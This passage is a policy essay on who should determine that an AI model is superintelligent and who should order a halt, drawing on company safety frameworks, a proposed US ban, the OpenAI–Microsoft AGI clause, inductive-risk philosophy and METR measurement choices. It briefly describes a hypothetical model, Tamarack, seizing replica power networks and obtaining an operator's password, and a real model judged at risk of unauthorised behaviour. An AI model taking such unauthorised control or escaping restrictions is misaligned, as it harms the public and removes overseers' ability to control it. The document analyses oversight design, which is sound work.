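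OpenAI partly separates finding from deciding. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Slower decisions thus have separate advisers and deciders, much as in a government, but in an emergency the people who receive the alert are supposed to stop the work themselves. The MIRI treaty combines finding and deciding in a similar way, except that OpenAI's leaders answer to one company and the Council's members answer to rival states.

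OpenAI began to tighten its reviews before the pause was over. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company hopes that this documentation will eventually amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the sort used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The same day, it announced that it was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' concerns. Beaumont reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

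OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or postpone the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

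OpenAI has also built a central control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so the company no longer depends on each researcher's program having its own off switch. This deals with one cause of the delay in September, but it does not shorten the time staff spend arguing about whether to give the order.

A company that halts itself also leaves its rivals free to continue. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with other laboratories in mind, and that competitors might struggle to agree. A public body with legal powers over all of them would not need their agreement.

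### Suspicion in both directions

The main objection to a single body is that people will suspect it of slanting its findings, either to use its powers or to avoid having to use them. OpenAI's pauses are open to both suspicions. Siddiqui points out that the company was discussing a slowdown while it was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI cited safety to justify a slowdown the shortage required anyway, or that it resumed training on 1 October because idle machines were expensive. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the company's effort in August legitimate. He may well be right, but OpenAI held most of the evidence that could have convinced a sceptic.

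Public agencies have less money at stake than companies, but they too can hesitate to issue an expensive order. In the autumn of 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the same agency that had closed Peach Bottom, feared that the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracks. They drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. When the plant finally closed, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money, although the commission's chairman disputed this.

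One remedy is to publish the criteria for a halt in advance, so that outsiders can check whether the body followed them. OpenAI had a published threshold for "Critical" ability in cyberattacks when it assessed its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI labelled "Critical", and the label required stronger safeguards. This suggests the finding was honest, though calling a product dangerously capable can also advertise it. The MIRI treaty has clear numbers for computing power, but its only criterion for pausing an approved run is that it be "worrisome". A Director-General who paused an American run and let a Chinese one continue would struggle to show that she had treated them alike. The drafters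 could add a list of test results that would normally justify a pause, and still let her act on dangers that nobody had foreseen.

Outsiders can also review a halt afterwards. A paused model still exists, so a second team can repeat the tests and find out whether the alarm was false. 日本時事新聞 reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack after it happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess the company's models and safeguards on site. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Reviewers who depend on the company for access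 are in a weaker position than an inspector general with a legal right to see the files. Reviewers would also have to examine some of the runs that the body allowed to continue, because reviewing only the halts would never reveal a run that it should have stopped.

The treaty includes the veto to guard against an overbearing Technical Body. China can cancel any pause, so it need not worry that the staff will invent dangers to cripple its AI industry. But a veto can correct only a false alarm. If the Technical Body sees Tamarack take over a power network and does nothing, perhaps for fear of annoying Washington, there is no order to veto, and the Council could step in only if both members agreed. A Director-General who wants a second term also risks more by stopping powerful projects than by leaving them alone. These incentives fit poorly with the drafters' belief that a single missed superintelligence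 could kill everyone.

The drafters could balance the veto by letting either state demand a temporary pause in a run already under way, just as its inspector can refuse to let one start. China could then pause Tamarack on 3 March even if the Technical Body had cleared it, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese model. Either state could also use this power to delay harmless projects that might give the other an advantage, so the drafters would have to limit how long a pause could last and how often a state could demand one.

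## The case for a halt that follows automatically from the finding

Whether separate bodies or a single body make the finding and decide on a halt, someone can still choose, after seeing the test results, whether work on Tamarack continues. The minister can refuse a halt, and a state on the MIRI treaty's council can cancel one. Supporters of an automatic halt want politicians to make that choice years earlier, when they write the law. A finding of superintelligence would then stop the work, and nobody would weigh the jobs and pension funds against the danger a second time.

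An automatic halt would eliminate the week between the determination and the order, but supporters care more about what the minister might decide during that week.

### The argument from commitment

Someone who sincerely favours a halt in advance may back out when the time comes. Suppose that in January the minister considers a future model that would bring the country £120 billion in benefits but carry a 2 per cent chance of a disaster costing £10 trillion. The expected loss is £200 billion, so a halt is the better choice. But like many people, she counts anything that will happen later at half its value. In January the benefits and the disaster are both in the future, so she compares £60 billion with £100 billion and favours a halt. By May Tamarack is ready to sell. The benefits would now be immediate, so she counts them in full, but any disaster is still in the future, so she still counts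 it at half. She compares £120 billion with £100 billion and lets the company continue, although she has learned nothing new about the danger.

If she can foresee in January that her resolve will weaken in May, she has a reason to support a law that takes the choice away from her. She also has a better chance of passing it early, because before anyone has built a superintelligence, no company can be sure that the halt will apply to its own product. By May, Tamarack's maker and the 9,000 employees in her constituency are certain that it will apply to theirs.

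A binding rule might also stop companies from building the system. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a similar argument in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, but if people do, it will put up dams to protect them. People expect the dams, so they build. An AI company might likewise spend billions on Tamarack in the belief that no minister would dare to waste a finished model. If its investors were sure the law left the minister no choice, they would probably put their money elsewhere.

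However, people also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose that by May the testers have found a reliable way to control Tamarack, and the chance of disaster has fallen to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss is now £50 billion, and letting the company continue is right even by the standards the minister held in January. An automatic rule would halt the work anyway. So the argument from commitment works only if temptation is likely to mislead future ministers more often than new evidence would show that today's legislators were wrong. Nobody knows much about how a superintelligence would behave, which is a reason to let the decision depend on what people learn later. On the other hand, a country that halts a model can still release it later, but it may not be able to recover from releasing a dangerous one.

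Legislators could get some of both advantages by making the halt automatic but letting parliament lift it by a vote. If parliament did nothing, the halt would continue. A minister who wanted Tamarack to resume work would have to persuade a majority in public and could not simply ignore the report.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill fixes in advance

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit building or deploying any system that meets its definition of superintelligence, so no official would have to decide whether the ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

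The bill's ban on "precursor" traits reaches further. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside a company. Reason counts six such traits. They include speeding up AI research and getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

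Tamarack shows how much these traits matter. Officials who compared it with leading experts would not call it a superintelligence, but they might well decide that its takeover of two replica power networks counts as hacking, in which case its maker could not legally keep it. This approach has an advantage in testing, because hacking can be measured much more directly than the ability to destroy humanity. But it would permanently ban systems that are dangerous in one respect and ordinary in most others.

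The bill's pause on advanced AI, by contrast, would not require a finding about any particular system. According to Stan, it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get the department's final approval before releasing a model publicly. For systems outside the ban, the same department would therefore judge models and have the power to block them.

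Sanders and Casar are less clear about who would determine that a system is superintelligent. According to their summary, the agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, so it would presumably make that determination. A board of experts would offer independent scientific advice, but the summary gives the board no power to decide.

The ban binds companies directly, so Tamarack's maker would have to apply the definition to its own model before the agency or anyone else did. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an executive who disregarded warning signs could go to prison without intending to build anything illegal. But to convict him, prosecutors would have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the law covered the system. So the agency could find Tamarack superintelligent on the balance of the evidence,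 and a jury could still acquit its maker on the same test results.

The summary sets out no procedure for appealing the agency's determination, but US courts can normally review an agency's final decision unless Congress has ruled that out. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A judge could therefore decide for herself whether "human" performance means that of a leading expert or an average practitioner, which would settle whether Tamarack is a superintelligence. She would probably be more reluctant to question how the testers scored the tasks.

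Destroying the model would make a mistake permanent, because nobody could test the model again. The bill would be safer on this point if it required the agency to keep the model in secure storage until court proceedings ended.

A legal consequence fixed in advance also does not always follow in practice, because the president may choose not to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and ByteDance missed the deadline. On 20 January, his first day in office, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept extending the delay until investors took over most of the American business a year later.

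The Sanders–Casar bill has not reached that stage. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Legislators would first have to define that term, which, as Reason points out, the September bill uses once without defining.

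### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar in a contract, but the trigger affected money and rights instead of halting development. The trigger was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and the two agreed on licences for "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that came after.

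Microsoft and OpenAI had to settle what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and for years OpenAI's own board was supposed to decide when the company had achieved it. Microsoft therefore stood to lose a fortune if its partner's board decided that it had. Willison relays a report from December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test would be easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures how well a system sells, so an AI that could run a country's power network would fail if nobody was willing to buy it.

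Under terms published on 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They also made less depend on that finding, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 with or without AGI. On 27 April 2026, the companies amended the terms to remove the panel's role (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the two sets of terms.

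| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
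| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Generally not before AGI | Allowed |

The new payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. As late as February, the companies had said that their definition of AGI and their process for recognising it were unchanged. OpenAI explained the April amendment as a way to give both sides certainty, and they evidently preferred a fixed date to a panel's verdict.

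The panel may never have had any members. Neither announcement names a member or explains how members would be chosen, and the companies do not appear to have announced any appointments between the two announcements. So the arrangement offers no evidence about whether either company would have accepted an unwelcome verdict.

The panel's design would also suit a halt badly. Its job was to check a declaration of AGI after OpenAI had made one, to protect Microsoft from a false declaration. OpenAI had reasons to make one, because AGI would free it from payments and exclusive terms. If AGI meant that OpenAI had to stop work, the company would have a strong reason not to declare it, and the panel might never have a declaration to review. A law that used such a panel would have to let it open a case on its own.

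### What companies do when a model crosses a threshold

Several AI companies have promised that if a model can do some dangerous thing, they will put certain safeguards in place, and that if they cannot, they will hold the model back or pause development. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, Holden Karnofsky called these promises *if-then commitments*. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

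Anthropic published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It did not wait to establish that the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because a company that has to prove the danger first can always delay acting by asking for another test.

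But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that went with those protections, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The threshold stayed the same, but crossing it now required less security.

The next threshold, whether a model could do the job of a junior researcher at Anthropic, was harder to apply. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Later that month the company rewrote its policy and withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that its thresholds were more ambiguous than expected, and that the world might become less safe if careful companies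 stopped while careless ones carried on. It would still delay development, broadly if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Both arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic could have made either in 2023. It gave up the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive, as we would expect from the argument from commitment. But it had also since learned more about how hard the thresholds were to apply, so the minister's two reasons for changing her mind are hard to tell apart here.

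OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as rewritten in April 2025, required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capabilities. If a model had "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, and it removed persuasion from the risks that could trigger the rules. OpenAI labeled Astra "Critical" in September 2026, but this did not lead to a lasting halt, and that same month the company was deciding whether to release a successor.

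Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is milder still. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels, the company reviews the safety case before releasing the model publicly. At all three companies, then, crossing a threshold mostly leads to more safeguards and another decision by the company's leaders.

### Where the pressure goes

When nobody can refuse a halt, anyone who wants to prevent it has to attack the finding. Tamarack beats average practitioners in most fields, but not leading experts. If the halt were automatic, the future of Tamarack's maker would depend on which group the testers chose for the comparison, and the company would lobby them to choose the experts. A minister who wanted to save the company would have to dispute the finding or keep anyone from making it, because she could no longer accept it and explain why she was taking the risk.

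American officials have declined to make a finding that would automatically trigger a penalty. US law requires the government to cut off most aid to a country whose army overthrows its elected leader. In July 2013, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, and the Obama administration announced that it would not decide whether a coup had taken place. When generals seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, the State Department called it a coup the next day. The United States gave Myanmar's government very little aid, so there was little to cut off.

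OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have had a similar effect on its research. In June 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had held back a paper that sorted AI systems into levels of general ability. Some of the magazine's sources thought publishing it could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and one said colleagues had raised the Microsoft deal as a reason for delay. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect the partnership.

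But the AI companies mostly changed the rule instead of disputing the finding. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced their test for AGI, then appointed a judge, at least on paper, and then decided that nothing should depend on the judge's decision. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to announce that a model had crossed the next threshold. These changes were easy to make because Anthropic could act alone, and OpenAI and Microsoft needed only each other's consent.

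A legal ban would be much harder to undo than a contract or a company policy, because both chambers of Congress would have to vote in public to repeal it and the president would normally have to sign. The companies' record therefore probably understates how hard people would press the testers under a law, since opponents who cannot change the rule can only contest the finding.

Legislators could protect the testers in several ways. The law could specify the comparison group and the time allowed for each task, so that nobody could argue about them after seeing the scores. It could also require an answer within, say, 30 days and impose the halt if none came. Such a rule would have prevented American officials from avoiding the consequence over Egypt by giving no answer. Legislators could also attach a smaller consequence to the finding. When the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken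 its obligations, for instance, it must report the country to the UN Security Council, but no sanctions follow automatically. A 60-day halt on Tamarack would give its maker less reason to attack the testers than a permanent ban. When the halt expired, though, the minister would again have to decide whether to let the company continue, and the model would already be finished.

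## Can a finding of superintelligence be free of political judgement?

Under all three designs, someone has to establish whether Tamarack is superintelligent. If the testers cannot do this without also judging how much risk the country should run, separating them from the minister will not keep political judgement out of their report. An automatic halt would be worse, because the testers alone would make that judgement.

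The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had asked themselves the question in that form.

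### How sure the testers must be

A little arithmetic makes Rudner's point exact. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed alarm, and p the probability that Tamarack is a superintelligence. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Continuing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. The halt is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

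p > F/(F + M)

Suppose a false alarm would cost £50 billion. The threshold is 50 per cent if a missed alarm would cost the same, and 1 per cent if it would cost 99 times as much, or £4.95 trillion.

Suppose two testers agree on every measurement and both put the probability that Tamarack is a superintelligence at 10 per cent. One thinks a false alarm and a missed superintelligence are equally bad. She calculates an expected cost of £45 billion for halting and £5 billion for continuing, so she would report that Tamarack is not a superintelligence. The other thinks a missed superintelligence is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. He calculates the same expected cost for halting but £495 billion for continuing, so he would report that Tamarack is a superintelligence.

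Ordinary legal standards of proof contain the same kind of choice. An official who calls Tamarack a superintelligence only if that is more likely than not treats a false finding and a missed one as equally bad, which hardly anyone in this debate believes. A law that requires a jury to be 95 per cent sure before convicting an executive treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. That ratio may be right for sending someone to prison but quite wrong for halting AI development.

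Estimating M also takes knowledge that testers do not have. If a foreign rival would soon build the same thing anyway, a national halt might prevent only a tenth of the harm. The colleague's M then falls to £495 billion and his threshold rises to about 9 per cent, so his answer is still "yes", but only narrowly. Someone who thinks a missed alarm could kill everyone might instead set M at a million times F. The threshold is then about one in a million, and no test could show that the chance is lower than that for a powerful new model, so every such model would count as a superintelligence whatever the testers found.

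### Jeffrey's reply

The testers could try to avoid a political judgement by reporting only the 10 per cent. Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey and too low for a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who just declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would therefore serve one of them badly.

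The argument applies well to Tamarack, because a ban can attach several consequences to one yes-or-no finding, even though they require different levels of certainty. A 10 per cent chance of superintelligence might easily justify a 60-day halt for more tests, but it would hardly justify permanently destroying the model, let alone imprisoning its makers.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 10 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10 per cent, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that it looked nothing like real science, whose textbooks state Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

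Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts critics' objections to Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She draws on the difference between private and public decisions, and on the form in which advisers must report. A tester can privately be unsure whether the chance is nearer 1 per cent or 8, but in a report she must pick a number or a phrase, and her choice has consequences. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means anything from 0 to 10 per cent. If the threshold for a halt is 1 per cent, that phrase could support either halting or continuing.

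A small error in a probability matters a great deal near the threshold, though it usually does little harm elsewhere. The threshold is very low for anyone who fears a catastrophe, so testers would have to distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance for a kind of system that nobody has observed before.

### Rat livers and power networks

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, rejected another assumption behind Jeffrey's division of labour, that the evidence reaches the scientist in a neutral state. She argued that scientists risk errors that could foreseeably harm people when they choose a method, classify what they see and interpret it. The people who receive the final probability never hear about most of these choices, so they cannot make them in the scientists' place.

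Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats dioxin for two years and mounted slices of their livers on slides. Pathologists have read the female rats' slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. By 1990 they had a new classification system meant to make such readings clearer, but the seven who read the slides that year still disagreed and settled cases by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

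A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which protects the public but may burden industry needlessly. One who counts none of them does the reverse. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but the two higher doses visibly damaged the livers, so an expert could tell which rats had received them. Douglas thought that when the evidence leaves a case open, scientists should consider who will suffer if they are wrong. She did not think that wanting to find a tumour justified finding one. The slides show only that such considerations could have influenced the diagnoses. The pathologists may have disagreed for purely technical reasons.

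Testers face similar cases with AI. Suppose Tamarack, which took over two replica power networks, also obtained an operator's password in a third but never used it. Whether the testers report two successes or three depends on what they mean by control, and the minister may see only the total.

Philosophers still disagree about how widely this argument applies. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend it against Brian MacGillivray, who denies that it applies to risk assessment. They argue that no formal method can settle the trade-offs.

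### Where the choices hide in AI testing

METR's best-known measurement, the *time horizon*, shows how much such choices can matter. METR gives a model software tasks and records how long human experts need for each. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

The first choice is how hard to try to draw out an ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run each task in the real test six times, within limits on time and text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that tests can reveal when a model reaches a dangerous threshold only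 if the testers draw out its abilities sufficiently. But testers can always try another scaffold or pay for longer runs, so those who most fear missing a dangerous ability will want to continue after their colleagues think it reasonable to stop.

The choice of tasks can change the answer just as much. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when only the tasks METR had kept private were counted. Most of the gap came from a handful of published AI research tasks at which the model excelled. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. A law banning models with a time horizon longer than an eight-hour working day would have banned this model if the full set of tasks was used, but not if only the private tasks were.

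The pass mark makes a bigger difference still. At 80 per cent success, the model's horizon was only a little over an hour. METR does not report a horizon for 99 per cent success, because that would take many more tasks and depend even more on details of method. No single pass mark suits every danger. An employer who wants to replace an engineer needs a model that nearly always succeeds, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only occasional success. Tamarack captured a quarter of the replica networks, so with a pass mark of 50 per cent it would be judged unable to take over power networks. Yet if it had an independent one-in-four chance against each of eight real networks, it would have a 90 per cent chance of capturing at least one.

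The human times used in the comparison are uncertain too. METR averaged the times of only those people who finished a task. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking account of those who failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but changed how fast they were doubling by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A legal definition would depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and METR's measure is therefore much weaker evidence of that than of how fast models are improving. Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

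METR's latest update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models did well on tasks whose answers a computer could check and worse on tasks that took judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether such a model exceeds people at "most" tasks depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the testers include.

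Not all of these choices are political. METR was trying to measure accurately, and no company had to stop work because of the tasks METR chose. But once a halt depends on the result, testers can foresee which mistake each option makes more likely. If accuracy doesn't settle the choice, they have to favour one mistake over the other, even if they never think of it that way.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends fixing capability thresholds when a test is designed, which makes them harder to manipulate afterwards. But someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a political choice can look like a technical definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to look for "substantial" increases in risk, and defines substantial as anything greater than detectable. A bigger trial can detect a smaller increase, so the size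 of increase that counts as substantial depends partly on the testers' budget.

### Why the Red Book kept assessors and regulators together

American regulators had this argument over chemicals. In *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, Deborah Mayo (1988) describes how EPA staff recommended priority action on formaldehyde just before Ronald Reagan became president. The agency's new leadership did not sign the recommendation and had the hazard data reassessed. The reassessment deleted the highest risk estimates and played down the studies in which rats had developed cancer.

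Industry had its own complaints about how agencies assessed risk, and the American Industrial Health Council proposed moving the science to a central panel outside the agencies. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, whether such a separation would help. The National Research Council committee's 1983 report, known as the Red Book, distinguished *risk assessment*, which describes the harm a substance may do to people, from *risk management*, which is deciding what to do after weighing that harm against costs and politics. The committee wanted every agency to keep the two clearly distinct in its reasoning, but it did not recommend housing them in separate organisations.

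One reason was that assessment requires judgement as well as science. The National Academies' chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* lists 25 points at which assessors must use judgement just to decide whether a substance is a hazard. One is whether to count benign tumours along with malignant ones, which can change the answer from no to yes. Numerical estimates also depend on such choices. Three standard models fitted to the same data gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion as the dose of a nitrosamine that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Assessors could in theory publish the result of every combination of choices, but 25 points with only two options each would produce more than 33 million results.

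So moving the assessors would move these policy choices into another body, which would then be politically accountable for them. The National Academies' chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* also gives practical objections. Where assessors and regulators already worked in different organisations, the committee saw delays and poor communication. Assessors need to know which measures the regulator is considering so they can estimate what each would achieve. Regulators need to ask the assessors how uncertain an estimate is. An agency that lost its assessors would still need scientists to interpret the reports it received. The agencies' record did not show that any one structure produced better assessments.

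The National Academies' *Recommendations* proposes other safeguards. Before deciding whether to regulate, an agency would publish a written assessment that separates its scientific basis from its policy basis. Independent scientists would review it, though the agency would not have to follow their advice. In an emergency, the agency could act first and then promptly send its assessment for review. *Recommendations* also calls for common guidelines on which assumptions to use when the science is unsettled. People could read these guidelines and object to them, but the guidelines would still be political. The US workplace safety agency, for example, adopted guidelines for cancer in 1980, and its next leaders planned to change them to fit their own policy.

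This is a serious difficulty for supporters of separate bodies, but the evidence behind it was thin. The committee said that data were sparse and that it had relied largely on its members' own experience. It studied mainly American agencies of the 1970s and left other countries out. It also focused on whether separation made assessments better, while supporters of separation care at least as much about whether the losing side believes them. The committee gave them some support on that point by warning that even the appearance of political influence can discredit an assessment. A published assessment would have made the changes to the formaldehyde data easier to spot, but it would not have stopped the agency's new leaders from ordering them.

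### A verdict, a probability or a description

Even if some judgement is always left to the testers, the form of their report affects how much. The table compares three forms the institute could use for Tamarack.

| The institute reports | The testers must judge | The minister must judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Tamarack is a superintelligence" | How to test it, what the results imply, what the law means and how sure to be | Whether to halt, without knowing how close the call was |
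| "There is a 10 per cent chance that it is" | How to test it, what the results imply and what the law means | How F compares with M, and whether to halt |
| "It took over two of eight replica networks", with the conditions of each test | How to test it and how to classify borderline results | Everything else, including what Tamarack could do outside the tests |

A description leaves the least political choice to the experts, but it leaves the minister with the hardest task, because she has to work out from two captured replicas what the model might do to a real country. She will probably ask an adviser in her own office, who would then make in private the judgement that the testers declined to make in public, and who may know less than they do.

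A yes-or-no finding of superintelligence is dangerous because it requires little of the minister. It doesn't show whether the testers were 11 per cent sure or 99 per cent sure, and it includes their own view of how much worse a missed alarm would be than a false one. If the testers make that judgement, the minister loses much of the choice that separating the finding from the decision to halt was supposed to give her.

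A probability is a reasonable compromise, provided the testers ask the right question. A 10 per cent chance that Tamarack is a superintelligence would combine uncertainty about what the system can do with uncertainty about what the statute means, such as which humans the system has to outperform. The institute could avoid this by estimating the chance of something concrete, such as Tamarack disabling the national grid within a month of escaping. The wording of the question matters as much here as it does when the FDA asks its advisers a question. The testers should still describe what they observed, so that others can check how they derived their estimate from two captured replicas.

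An automatic halt needs a yes or no at some point, but legislators can decide how sure the testers must be. They could order a halt whenever the estimated chance of a defined catastrophe exceeds, say, 5 per cent. Setting that figure would publicly commit them to the view that failing to halt when necessary is 19 times as bad as halting unnecessarily. Companies seldom make this judgement explicit in their own rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

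A numerical threshold would give the testers a new way to avoid trouble, since a tester who dreads closing a company can write 4 per cent instead of 6 to stay below it. The institute could make such shading harder by having each tester record an estimate before seeing anyone else's, and by publishing all of them. It could also ask for estimates on smaller questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether Tamarack will capture the next replica network, and check over the years which testers' estimates had been too low.

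## The IAEA: inspectors report and member states decide

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in Vienna in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not using their nuclear material to build them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, those countries must accept these checks, called *safeguards*, on all their nuclear material. The agency's inspectors can establish that a country has broken the rules, but they cannot order it to stop.

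### From the inspectors to the Security Council

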